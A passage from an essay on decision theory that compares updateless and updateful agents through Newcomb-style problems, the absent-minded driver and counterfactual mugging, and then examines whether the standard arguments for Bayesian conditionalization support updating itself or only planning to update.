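| Policy | Chance of a letter | Loss if it comes | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
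| Pay | 99% | $100 | $10,000 | $199 |
| Refuse | 1% | $10,000 | $0 | $100 |

The best policy is to refuse, but an evidential agent that has received the letter pays, because it considers only the third column. Given the letter, paying means no termites and a loss of $100, while refusing means termites and a loss of $10,000. But a policy of paying doesn't prevent termites. The house has them just as often, only on days when no letter comes, and the agent also pays $100 on every day when one does. Soares and Levinstein likewise write that paying only changes when the letter is sent. An evidential agent that could choose a policy before the mail arrived would choose to refuse.

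Knowing itself well does not help an evidential agent either. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the agent pays even if it is already sure that it will pay. It avoids paying only if it gives paying a probability of zero, because it then cannot conditionalize on paying.

A causal agent refuses to pay, as the best plan requires. Paying can't affect whether the house has termites, so it leaves the agent $100 worse off however likely the agent thinks termites are. If the agent knows that it refuses such demands, it concludes from the letter that the house is infested, and it still keeps its $100. An updateful agent can therefore follow the best plan even when its policy affects what it observes. The causal agent does so here because refusing causes it to keep the money. The updateless agent has a further reason to refuse, since the letter will then hardly ever come.

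### The same choice twice

The third assumption can fail without any predictor. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he needs to leave the highway at the second exit (payoff 4). The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The driver is absent-minded, so at either exit he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

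He therefore can't plan to drive past the first exit and take the second. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

He sets off with this plan and comes to an intersection. On every trip he reaches the first intersection, and on two-thirds of trips he also reaches the second. The first therefore makes up 1/(1 + 2/3), or 60%, of all the intersections he comes to, and Piccione and Rubinstein take 0.6 as his natural degree of belief that he is at the first one. If he now reconsiders p, he gets

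0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

The plan scores 1.6 on this measure, but p = 1/3 scores 1.8, so he wants to exit more often. If he follows this reasoning at every intersection, his average payoff per trip falls from 4/3 to 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because the driver changes his mind even though his preferences are the same and he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection. Conditionalizing on something that was certain changes no probabilities. The calculation of 0.6, they point out, resembles Bayes' formula only in its notation. The divisor, 1 + 2/3, is the average number of intersections per trip, which is not a probability. The proof of agreement fails here because one prescription governs two decisions, and the driver cannot tell from his belief about where he is how many of them he controls.

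Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but are consistent. The arithmetic supports them if the driver is a causal agent, who treats his behavior at the other intersection as fixed and considers only the present choice. If he is at the first intersection and continues, he can expect 2 from the rest of the trip. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

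An evidential driver expects to make the same choice at both intersections, so for him a change in p applies to both. He can also keep to the plan if he forms his beliefs differently. Every trip includes at least one intersection, so reaching one gives him no evidence about how this trip will go. Suppose he first assigns each whole trip its original probability, then divides that probability among the trip's intersections. The value of any p is then still 4p − 3p², and 2/3 is still best.

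Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, call the rule that counts intersections "generalized thirding" and the rule that starts from whole trips "generalized double halving". They report that a strategy that is optimal in advance always passes two tests, one pairing causal theory with thirding and the other pairing evidential theory with double halving. The paradox arises because the driver mixes the pairs. He changes his behavior at both intersections at once, as an evidential agent would, but counts intersections, as a causal agent should. The opposite mixture fails too. A causal driver who uses double halving assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection. He values continuing at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, so he always continues and ends up at the motel.

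A plan can pass such a test even if the test gives the driver no reason to follow it. The causal driver is indifferent between continuing and exiting, so his reasoning at the intersection gives him no reason to pick a probability of 2/3, and he has to rely on the plan he made at the bar.

Absent-mindedness of this kind can occur without bad memory. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an organization that has to give the same simple instructions to agents who act at different times. Tewolde and colleagues add software that runs in many places without sharing information, and AI agents that other people test in simulation before dealing with them.

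### Treating a prediction as a second decision

Some predictor problems become versions of the driver's problem if the predictor works by simulating the agent. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent then can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a causal agent that gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it is the simulation, taking only the large box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 there. If it is the real agent, doing so costs it $1,000. Taking only the large box therefore gains it $499,500 on average, so a causal agent can follow the best policy while still reasoning causally and updating.

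The same reasoning works in the counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by simulating the agent. An agent that seems to see tails may be in the simulation that Omega runs after heads, where its answer can earn $10,000. Updating on what it seems to see therefore doesn't rule out heads.

Cooper and colleagues examine how far this approach extends by describing the predictor's behavior as a function of the agent's probability of choosing each act. If the function is differentiable, they can assign beliefs about being a simulation, or something like one, that make the best policy acceptable to a causal agent. If it is only continuous, they can approximate this result as closely as they like with a series of models. If it is discontinuous, in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind make the best policy acceptable. Where the method works, it shows only that a causal agent can accept the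 best policy, and the agent may accept others too.

### Taking the bomb

In the cases so far, following the plan costs $100 or $1,000, and we can easily imagine a sensible person doing it. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes a case where following the plan is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but may contain a bomb, which would burn anyone who takes that box slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box it would take. She put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted the agent would take the right-hand one, and otherwise put nothing there. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent can see a bomb in the left-hand box, along with a note in which the predictor explains that she expected it to take the right-hand one.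 Nobody else is left alive in the universe, so the agent's choice can't affect its reputation or any later dealings.

Causal and evidential agents pay the $100. MacAskill's target is functional decision theory, which recommends going left and taking the bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares developed this theory, and Soares and Levinstein describe it as a generalization of Wei Dai's updateless theory. The updateless formula also recommends going left if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. An agent whose policy is to go right on seeing a bomb almost always finds one and pays $100, while an agent whose policy is to go left almost always finds an empty box and pays nothing. If burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, the policy of going left has an expected cost of D divided by 10<sup>24</sup>, which is less than $100 if D is below 10<sup>26</sup>.

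MacAskill argues that this result violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring should take the act with the highest utility. He argues that the agent doesn't need expected utility because it has no uncertainty to average over. He answers the objection that nobody is ever fully certain by saying that a similar principle holds for near-certainty.

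In comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski compares the objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favor. The bet was still a good one, and the gambler accepted the possibility of losing when he made it. Demski also argues that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. MacAskill does so by giving the predictor's error rate, which implies that agents who go left hardly ever see a bomb. Demski would judge a decision rule by how well it does across the whole process, which means judging it by the prior.

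This reply shows that going left follows from a coherent standard, but not that an agent facing the bomb should accept that standard. MacAskill's principle implies that it shouldn't. The gambler can't take back his bet, whereas this agent can still pay $100 and live. Whether the two sides are answering different questions, one about policies and the other about acts, is also disputed. Academic opinion is against the theory. According to the blog essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), it has fewer than five academic adherents.

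Another of MacAskill's objections is less successful. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tastes both avocado and hummus and prefers hummus. MacAskill claims that an agent who judges by the prior would still choose avocado. But Demski points out that the best policy under the prior is to choose whichever turns out to taste better. The problem is separable, so judging by the prior and updating lead to the same choice.

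Wei Dai showed, also in a comment, that the answer depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If it saw an empty left-hand box, the best policy is to go left on seeing no bomb and right on seeing one. An agent that sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made her rare mistake, and an updateless agent pays the $100 like everyone else. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. Dai thinks that a selfish person could then reasonably go right, since a simulation that is about to end has nothing to lose, while a real person would burn. Updateless theory as he defined it can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world and not to the one person in them who is "me". Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would have wanted to commit beforehand to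 going left. Dai agreed, but he did not know how to answer someone who says that he made no such commitment and now prefers to live.

### A test for any problem

To find out whether a problem can separate the best plan from the best act after updating, pick an observation and imagine changing what the agent would do in response to it, while leaving the rest of its policy alone. Then ask three questions:

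1. Does the change affect how likely the agent is to make that observation, or what is likely to be true when it does?
2. Does the change affect what the agent gets in branches where it never makes that observation?
3. Can the agent make that observation more than once in the same course of events, without knowing which time it is?

If the answers are no for every observation, the agent can wait, update and do what then looks best. If any answer is yes, the two methods may still lead to the same act, and only calculating the expected payoffs will show whether they do. For example, if Omega had offered $90 on heads instead of $10,000, the answer to the second question would still be yes, but a policy of paying would lose $5 on average, so both agents would refuse.

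The test also applies when the predictor is an ordinary, fallible person. Suppose an employer offers training worth 50 to a worker, but only if she expects him to stay for a year afterwards. Staying would cost him 10 in better offers elsewhere, and she predicts correctly 80% of the time whether a worker will stay. After the training, leaving looks better by 10. Under the prior, however, a policy of staying is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32 and a policy of leaving is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10. The answer to the first question is yes, because what he would do once trained affects whether he gets the training. If she chose trainees by an exam unrelated to whether they would stay, all three answers would be no, and he could decide about the better offers when they came.

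## Do the arguments for Bayesian updating support updating, or only planning to update?

The axioms of probability constrain a person's beliefs at a single moment, but not how those beliefs change over time, so an updateful agent needs some other reason to conditionalize on what it observes. Four of the best-known arguments for conditionalizing start before any evidence arrives and compare plans for changing one's beliefs. They show that conditionalizing is the best plan, and most of them judge plans by the prior, as an updateless agent does. This leaves open whether they also give anyone a reason to conditionalize once the evidence is in.

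### Four arguments for one plan

An agent's credence in a claim is the probability it assigns to that claim. In the lamp problem, the prior assigns 0.48 to world A with a red light and 0.12 to world B with a red light, so conditionalizing on red raises the credence in A from 0.6 to 0.8. Suppose an agent plans to overreact to red by raising its credence in A to 0.9. What is wrong with this plan?

David Lewis answered that a bookmaker could exploit such an agent. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one but that together cost her money whatever happens. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* sets out Lewis's argument, which Teller first published in 1973. In the lamp example, the bookmaker starts by offering a bet, before the lamp lights up, that is void if the light is green. If the light is red, the agent loses $20 in world A and wins $80 in world B. This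 is fair under the prior, because 0.48 × $20 and 0.12 × $80 both come to $9.60. If the lamp then shows red, the agent's probability for world A goes to 0.9, and it regards as fair a second bet that wins $10 in world A and loses $90 in world B. Together the two bets lose $10 in either world. With a side bet that wins the agent $4 on red and loses it $6 on green, the bookmaker makes $6 whatever the lamp shows. Against an agent that planned to underreact, he would reverse the first two bets. Skyrms proved in 1987 that no such strategy works against an agent that plans to conditionalize, given an assumption about the evidence, which is discussed below.

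The bookmaker has to know the agent's plan in advance. In Gallow's example, someone pays 60 cents for a dollar bet on a claim, learns something that lowers her credence in it to 0.4, and then pays 60 cents for a dollar bet against it. She is certain to lose 20 cents, but she has done nothing irrational, because nobody could have foreseen which way the evidence would point. The bookmaker also can't plan a sure win against an agent that picks its new credence at random. The argument therefore counts against a settled rule for responding to evidence, not against any single change of mind.

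Brown's 1976 argument, which Pettigrew (2012) presents in lecture notes, uses an ordinary decision instead of a bookmaker. After seeing the evidence, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility under its new beliefs. Suppose act a yields 10 in world A and act b yields 50 in world B. After red, an agent with credence 0.8 in A values a at 8 and b at 10, so it takes b. An agent with credence 0.9 values them at 9 and 5, so it takes a. Under the prior, b contributes 0.12 × 50 = 6 in the red branch and a contributes 4.8, so planning to overreact by moving to 0.9 lowers expected utility by 1.2. The mistake doesn't affect every decision, since both agents take a with the original payoffs of 10 and 12. But no plan for revising beliefs has a higher expected utility under the prior than conditionalizing, and every other plan does worse in at least one possible decision.

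Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, leave money and acts out of it and ask which plan will bring the agent's beliefs closest to the truth. Let S(c, w) be the accuracy of the credences c in world w. For the lamp, S could be one minus the square of the gap between the credence in A and the truth, which counts as 1 if A is the actual world and 0 if it isn't. This measure is strictly proper. That means that for any probabilities p, the expected accuracy

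Σ<sub>w</sub> p(w) × S(c, w)

is highest when c = p and lower for every other c.

Now suppose that exactly one of the propositions E<sub>1</sub>, …, E<sub>n</sub> is true, and that the agent will learn whichever one it is. A plan assigns credences c<sub>i</sub> to each E<sub>i</sub>. Its expected accuracy under the prior P is

Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>w in E<sub>i</sub></sub> P(w) × S(c<sub>i</sub>, w)

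For a world w in E<sub>i</sub>, P(w) equals P(E<sub>i</sub>) × P(w | E<sub>i</sub>), so the sum becomes

Σ<sub>i</sub> P(E<sub>i</sub>) × [Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w | E<sub>i</sub>) × S(c<sub>i</sub>, w)]

Each c<sub>i</sub> appears in only one term, so the agent can maximize each term separately. The bracket is the expected accuracy of c<sub>i</sub> under the probabilities P(· | E<sub>i</sub>). By strict propriety, it is highest only when c<sub>i</sub> = P(· | E<sub>i</sub>). The best plan is therefore to conditionalize on whatever the agent learns, and this plan is uniquely best for evidence with a positive prior probability.

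The argument has the same structure as the agreement proof for separable problems, with beliefs in place of acts. In the lamp example, the plan to conditionalize has an expected accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.814 for overreacting to red and 0.76 for ignoring the lamp.

Briggs and Pettigrew's accuracy-dominance argument scores an agent's prior and plan as a pair, by adding up the accuracy of its credences before and after the evidence. It compares these scores in each world instead of averaging over worlds. If the agent plans not to conditionalize, some other pair is more accurate in every possible world. This can't happen if the agent plans to conditionalize. For example, suppose an agent learns nothing, yet its credence that A is the actual world drifts from 0.6 to 0.8. Its squared errors add up to 0.20 in world A and 1.00 in world B. Holding 0.7 at both times would have reduced these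 to 0.18 and 0.98.

### Why should the later agent carry out the plan?

Suppose the lamp has come on red. The plan's expected accuracy was a sum over both colours, and part of it came from a green light that the agent now knows it will not see. The agent can't use its current beliefs to choose a credence either, because strict propriety means it expects whatever credence it holds to be the most accurate, whether that is 0.9 or 0.8. The dominance argument doesn't help, because the agent that drifted from 0.6 to 0.8 can no longer change the 0.6, and no other credence is closer to the truth than 0.8 in both worlds. If the later agent is to have a reason to prefer 0.8, the weights used to calculate expected accuracy must come from somewhere other than its present beliefs.

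Anyone who answers that the agent should conditionalize because that plan was best in advance is using the updateless agent's principle. They rank policies by the prior and follow the best one after seeing red, without ranking the policies again. The same reasoning implies that the agent should pay Omega $100 after tails. Someone could reply that beliefs and acts differ in this respect, but they would then have to explain the difference.

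Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, points out that arguments of this kind always need a second premise about sticking to plans, which can't cover every plan. The plan with the highest expected accuracy is to believe all and only the truths, whatever they turn out to be, and nobody is irrational for failing to carry it out. He proposes that a person should carry out her best plan for a condition if she has learned that the condition holds and nothing more. If she has learned less, she may not know that the plan applies, and if she has learned more, she may have good reason to drop it, like someone who planned to sell a lottery ticket for $100 and then learns that it won.

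He admits that he has no argument against a person who rejects all such requirements, and offers an imaginary conversation instead. Someone decided yesterday that if it rained, a raincoat would be better than an umbrella. Today she carries an umbrella, and explains that she changed her mind when she learned it was raining. Her friend is baffled, because yesterday's decision was already about what to do if it rained.

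The friend's reaction seems right, but only because a raincoat has no use except in the rain. In the counterfactual mugging, planning to pay on tails is beneficial because of what happens on heads. Zendejas Medina's argument for his premise has two steps. First, if what an agent learns rules out no tails worlds, its preferences between plans for tails should stay the same. Second, once it has learned tails, it should carry out the plan it prefers. An agent that preferred "if tails, pay" before the toss because of the $10,000 must then pay. To refuse, it would have to reject the first step and hold that learning tails gave it a reason to reconsider. Zendejas Medina's formulas avoid this result by valuing a plan in each world only by the act it prescribes there, so they leave out what a plan for tails brings about on heads.

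A different argument applies directly to the later agent, who has already seen the evidence. Leitgeb and Pettigrew proposed it, and Pettigrew lost confidence in it for a time but defends it again in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). The agent weights a credence's accuracy in each world by that world's prior probability, then adds up the results only for worlds that its evidence leaves open. After red, it gives world A a weight of 0.48 and world B a weight of 0.12, and ignores the green worlds. A credence of 0.8 then scores 0.504 for accuracy, and a credence of 0.9 scores 0.498. Conditionalizing always scores highest, because these weights are the posterior probabilities multiplied by a constant.

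Pettigrew quotes two objections from Gallow and tries to answer them. The first is that the usual defences of expected utility don't cover weights that add up to less than one. Pettigrew replies by deriving the rule from simpler principles, including that an agent should prefer an option that does better in every world compatible with its evidence. The second objection is that someone who values only accuracy has been given no reason to disregard worlds just because they conflict with the evidence. Pettigrew replies that valuing accuracy means valuing being accurate in the actual world, and the evidence shows that certain worlds aren't actual.

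This gives the later agent a reason to update that doesn't depend on what was best in advance. It also implies that the agent should refuse to pay in the mugging, because refusing leaves it $100 better off in every world compatible with tails. Pettigrew's argument for updating, rather than only planning to update, thus relies on the principle that an updateless agent rejects.

Other philosophers deny that the later agent is always bound. Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* starts from an example of David Christensen's. He thinks the chance of rain is 25%, his wife thinks it is 50%, and a bookmaker who bets with each of them is guaranteed a $1 profit. Nobody concludes that spouses must agree about the weather, so it is unclear why a person must agree with her earlier self. Easwaran and Stern answer that coherence matters to a group, whether of people or of one person's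 successive selves, to the extent that its members share a value and can coordinate to pursue it. One person's successive selves usually do share a value and can coordinate. Nesov's agent, however, hears of Omega's game only after the toss, so its earlier self had no chance to coordinate, and on this view the pressure to pay seems weak.

By contrast, Schwarz (2025) holds in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that Dutch books over time and foreseeable losses of accuracy do bear on what it is rational to believe. On his view, an agent should therefore sometimes keep a belief that its earlier evidence supported but its later evidence doesn't.

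### When accuracy and utility recommend different beliefs

The arguments from expected utility and expected accuracy favour the same plan in the lamp problem, but different plans in the counterfactual mugging. Let h be the credence in heads that the agent plans to have on seeing tails. The agent's accuracy in that branch will be 1 − h², which is highest at h = 0. The coin is fair whatever the agent believes, and the agent's accuracy if it lands heads doesn't depend on h. Conditionalizing on tails, which gives heads zero credence, therefore still maximizes expected accuracy.

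Now suppose the agent has to act on its posterior, as Brown assumes, and that it counts the $10,000 as a result of paying. It will then pay only if

h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100 ≥ 0

which requires h to be at least 1/101, or about 0.0099. (At exactly 1/101 it is indifferent.) Under the prior, a plan that leads to paying is better by $4,950. Expected utility therefore recommends that the agent look at a coin that has landed tails and keep a credence of at least 1/101 that it landed heads.

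Brown's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that an act's payoff in a given world is the same whatever plan the agent has for revising its beliefs. Here, the agent's payoff on heads depends on what its beliefs would lead it to do on tails.

A credence of 1/101 in a known falsehood lowers the agent's accuracy on tails by only about 0.0001, but the credence the agent needs depends on the stakes, and is c/(c + B) if Omega asks for c and offers B. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post, describes a version in which Omega looks at a marble in an urn, gives 1,000 units of utility if it is red, and asks for 1,000 if it is blue. If the agent's prior credence in red is 0.6, the policy of paying has an expected utility of 600 − 400 = 200. But an agent that acts on its posterior will pay only if it is still at least 50% confident of red after learning that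 the marble is blue.

Beliefs that lead the agent to pay Omega also cost it money elsewhere. After tails, an agent with a credence of 1/101 in heads regards $1 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $101 if the coin landed heads. A bookmaker could repeatedly sell it these worthless tickets. The most useful beliefs therefore depend on whether the agent expects to meet Omega or the bookmaker, but the most accurate beliefs are the same in either case. The agent has to choose between accuracy and the $4,950 only because it must act on its posterior. If it could base its choices on something else, it could be certain of tails and still pay Omega.

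Conditionalizing can fail to maximize even accuracy when an agent's beliefs influence what they are about. In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, Horowitz (2025) imagines that she is buying a pet for her son and will choose a green lizard, a red salamander or a spotted salamander. She wants you to be right and is uncannily good at matching her choice to your beliefs. If you believe the pet is red or believe it is spotted, she buys that salamander, and if you are undecided, she tosses a coin. You learn that the pet is a salamander. The sensible response seems to be a credence of one half in each colour, which gives an accuracy of 0.75 on the squared measure. But if you plan to be certain that the pet is red, she will buy the red one and your accuracy will be 1.

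The proof breaks down because the belief has a causal effect on the world it describes, so P(w | E<sub>i</sub>) is no longer the same for every plan. Horowitz takes the case as a sign that planning is the wrong way to think about updating. People judge a plan by what will be true when they carry it out, which brings in facts beyond the evidence. She concludes that conditionalizing is a bad plan but a good disposition. An observer can assess a disposition by asking whether the new beliefs are accurate in light of what the person has learned and her earlier opinions. Someone who was sure that a lizard would be green, and who responds to "it's a lizard" by becoming confident that it is blue, fails this test whatever she had planned.

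### Evidence that overlaps or that the agent can't identify

The proof also assumed that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. It assumed that the agent learns that one. If the possible pieces of evidence overlap, a bookmaker can exploit an agent *because* it conditionalizes.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 2, and the host, who knows where the prize is, truthfully tells her either "it isn't behind door 1" or "it isn't behind door 3". If the prize is behind door 2, both statements are true and he picks one at random. If she conditionalizes on the statement itself, her credence in door 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever one she hears. Before the host speaks, a bookmaker can buy a ticket from her for $20 that pays $60 if the prize is behind door 2. Afterward, the bookmaker can sell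 her an identical ticket for $30, so she loses $10 wherever the prize is.

She would be safe if she conditionalized on the host having told her this. He is twice as likely to say "it isn't behind door 3" when the prize is behind door 1 as when it is behind door 2, so her credence in door 2 would stay at 1/3. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proves that in general the most accurate plan on learning E is to conditionalize on having learned E. The possible pieces of evidence may overlap, but exactly one of the propositions "the strongest thing I learn is E<sub>1</sub>", "the strongest thing I learn is E<sub>2</sub>" and so on will be true, so Greaves and Wallace's proof applies to these propositions. This plan agrees with conditionalizing on E only if the agent is certain in advance that it will learn E if and only if E is true. According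 to Zendejas Medina, Matthias Hild had already reached the corresponding result for Dutch books in 1998.

Gallow concludes that Lewis's argument proves something its supporters don't want, which is that an agent immune from Dutch books must respond to evidence in a way that depends partly on what she might have learned instead. Conditionalization, as philosophers usually state it, makes the right response depend only on the prior and the evidence. Lewis himself had in mind an idealized thinker who could never mistake her evidence, and for such a thinker the possible pieces of evidence would always form a partition.

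The obvious repair is to adopt Schoenfield's rule, but many philosophers reject one of its consequences. An agent that conditionalizes on having learned E becomes certain that it has learned E, so it can never be unsure what its evidence is. Externalists about evidence think that a rational person can be. In one of their standard examples, you are about to open your eyes. If all goes well, you will see your hand and learn that you have one. If a demon is deceiving you, you have no hand and will learn only that you seem to see one, although you won't be able to tell that this is all you have learned. Suppose you give the good case a prior probability of 0.90, the demon 0.05, and seeing no hand 0.05. If the demon deceives you, conditionalizing on "I seem to see a hand" leaves you about 95% confident that you have one, whereas conditionalizing on having learned only that, as Schoenfield's rule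 requires, makes you certain that you don't.

That would be perfectly accurate, but it is absurd advice for someone who can't tell that she is in the bad case. Zendejas Medina compares her to a poker player who has planned to raise if she has the best hand. The player does have it, but the cards she can see suggest otherwise, and nobody would blame her for not raising. Similarly, the deceived person has not learned the condition "I have learned only that I seem to see a hand", so she isn't required to carry out her best plan for it. She has learned that she seems to see a hand, and her best plan for that condition is to conditionalize on it. He uses this to build new arguments for conditionalization that don't require the evidence to form a partition. They depend even more than the old ones on his premise about carrying out plans.

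Philosophers have not settled on a replacement for the original proof. Gallow argued in 2021 that a person should judge a plan by what happens if she adopts it, allowing for the chance that she will carry it out wrongly. This leads to a third rule, which gives the same results as Schoenfield's for an ideal agent that knows it will make no mistakes. Horowitz cites a 2025 paper by Meehan and Zhang for a further argument that people should sometimes prefer not to conditionalize.

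Updateless agents face this problem too, because an updateless agent can follow its policy only if it can identify its observation history. If externalists are right, the policy that is best in theory may assign one belief or act to "seems to see a hand and has learned nothing more" and another to "sees a hand", and the agent may be unable to tell which case it is in.

### What the arguments assume about choice

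None of the four arguments shows that an agent should choose its acts by its posterior. Brown assumes that it will, and so does Lewis's bookmaker, who needs the agent to accept the second bet because of its new credence. Under the prior, taking both of the main bets is worth −$6, while taking the first and declining the second after red is worth $0. An updateless agent therefore declines the second bet, whether its credence in A at that point is 0.8, 0.9 or nothing definite. The two arguments from money give such an agent no reason to have a posterior. The accuracy arguments do give it a reason to have one, if it has beliefs about the lamp and wants them to be true, but they give it no reason to use those beliefs when it chooses.

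An updateful theorist can accept the plan-based arguments and still refuse to pay Omega. He can hold that the later agent has to follow a plan only if the plan's value in each branch depends on nothing outside that branch. This restriction keeps conditionalization for ordinary evidence and leaves the mugged agent free to refuse. But it excludes the cases in dispute, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks that effects on other branches count. Pettigrew's argument has the same weakness for the updateless theorist, because it starts by discarding the worlds the evidence has ruled out. The updateless theorist can point out that many defenders of Bayesian updating already rank plans by the prior. But he can't infer that they must rank acts that way too, because they may treat the ranking as a test of whether a person's opinions fit together and not as a reason for her to act.

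Gallow's comment on Pettigrew's essay shows how far even an updateful theory may have to separate belief from choice. In the example, miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and someone has to decide which shaft, if either, to block against a flood. Her evidence implies that the miners are in shaft A, but she hasn't updated on it and still thinks the two shafts equally likely. The best choice by her current credences is the compromise of blocking neither, but by Pettigrew's principle she should block shaft A, because that is best in every world consistent with her evidence. Pettigrew accepts that she should choose by her prior, restricted to what she has learned, even though those probabilities are not her current credences.

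## Can an agent update its beliefs and still decide from its prior?

An agent can be certain the coin landed tails and still pay Omega if it separates what it believes from how it evaluates plans. It updates its beliefs by conditionalization, like any other agent, but still ranks plans by its prior. On this proposal, "updateless" describes only how the agent evaluates plans.

An agent that updates its beliefs but decides from its prior still uses its posterior in every choice it makes, although it may seem not to. Rearranging the updateless formula shows this.

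### Effects inside and outside the agent's own branch

Suppose the agent has reached a history h, which had prior probability P(h). It compares the acts it could prescribe for h and leaves the rest of its policy alone. Suppose also that this choice has no influence on how likely h is. If the policy prescribes act a at h, its expected utility under the prior is

E[U | π] = P(h) × E[U | h, a] + (1 − P(h)) × E[U | not h, a]

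The last expectation is what the agent gets on average when h does not occur, given that it would have done a if h had occurred. P(h) is the same for every act, so dividing by it leaves the ranking unchanged. The agent therefore needs the act that maximizes

E[U | h, a] + ((1 − P(h)) / P(h)) × E[U | not h, a]

The first term is the posterior expected utility of a, which is all that an updateful agent considers. The second, the cross-branch term, is the average utility in all the other branches multiplied by the prior odds against h. Only differences between acts matter, so the agent can measure that average from any convenient baseline, such as what it would get by refusing.

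In the mugging, tails had a prior probability of one half, so the odds factor is 1. Paying is worth

−100 + 1 × 10,000 = 9,900

and refusing is worth 0. The figure is twice the $4,950 of the original calculation because the agent has divided by one half. With a biased coin the factor changes. If tails had a prior probability of 0.9, the factor would be 1/9 and paying would be worth about 1,011. The agent refuses once the prior probability of tails exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. The less probable its history was, the more the other branches count, and long histories are usually very improbable.

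The cross-branch term can combine gains and losses. If No-mega, the being who rewards agents that would refuse Omega, has a prior probability of 0.2, then the history "Omega appears and the coin lands tails" has probability 0.4. The remaining 0.6 consists of 0.4 for Omega with heads, where being a payer gains $10,000, and 0.2 for No-mega, where it loses $10,000. The average gain over these branches is $3,333 and the odds factor is 1.5, so paying is worth −$100 + $5,000 = $4,900. The agent therefore pays, and its calculation includes the loss from No-mega even though it knows No-mega is not there.

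In a separable problem, the cross-branch term is the same for every act and drops out, leaving the updateful agent's rule. If the choice at h influences the probability of h, as in transparent Newcomb, the agent can't divide by a common factor and has to compare the original sums. The formula also tests only one act at a time, so the agent still has to compare whole policies to find the best one. In the experiment that pays only if the agent's choices for heads and tails match, always taking $10 passes the test at both histories, although always taking $20 is better.

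### What the agent believes after tails

If someone asks the mugged agent what it will see when it looks at the coin again, it should predict tails. It should also decline the bookmaker's $1 ticket that pays $101 if the coin landed heads. Buying the ticket costs $1 in the tails branch and changes nothing in the heads branch, so its value is −1. Suppose instead that the bookmaker could predict the agent and, on heads, paid $101 to anyone who would have bought the ticket on tails. Buying would then be worth −1 + 101 = 100, and the agent would buy. The agent believes the coin landed tails in both cases, but its purchase affects the heads branch only in the second.

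If the agent is asked for its credence in heads after seeing tails, and its answer will be scored for accuracy in whichever branch it is in, it should say zero. The best policy under the prior is then to state the posterior, as in Dai's urn example. The agent still gives heads a weight of one half when choosing a plan, but a listener who took that number for a forecast would make bad predictions. Other incentives can change what the agent should say, because making a statement is also an act. If Omega paid $10,000 on heads to agents that would say "heads" after seeing tails, the agent would say "heads" without believing it.

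One might object that a credence must guide choice to count as a credence. Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s to measure a person's degrees of belief by the bets she will accept. By this measure, the mugged agent's credences are inconsistent. Giving up $100 for the sake of $10,000 on heads suggests a credence in heads of at least 1/101, while turning down a cheaper ticket for the same prize suggests a lower one. A defender of the separation can reply that bets measure belief only when they have no effects on other branches. On all such bets, the agent's behavior fits its posterior.

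The posterior also guides the agent when it pays Omega. Suppose the agent has two sealed envelopes and Omega will accept either. The agent's evidence makes it 90% likely that the left one holds $100 and the right one $500, and 10% likely that the amounts are swapped. Handing over the left envelope costs $140 on average, and handing over the right one costs $460. The agent pays because of Omega's reward on heads. That reward depends only on whether the agent would hand over an envelope, so the agent uses its posterior to choose which one and gives up the left.

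This shows that an updateless agent can have ordinary beliefs, but not that it must, since an agent that only follows a finished policy tree behaves the same way. Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher who has tried to turn UDT into a workable algorithm, describes evidence in a way that fits this design. On Diffractor's account, observations tell an agent where it is in the tree of possible histories but don't justify treating the rest of the tree as nonexistent. Diffractor also compares the agent's possible situations to players in a game, who share one utility function if they all evaluate from the prior. If each of them updates, each cares only about its own branch, and their interests conflict.

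An agent that locates itself in the tree gets the same information as it would by conditionalizing, so Diffractor's account and the view that separates belief from standpoint imply the same behavior. They differ over whether to call the result of an observation a new belief or a position in an old plan.

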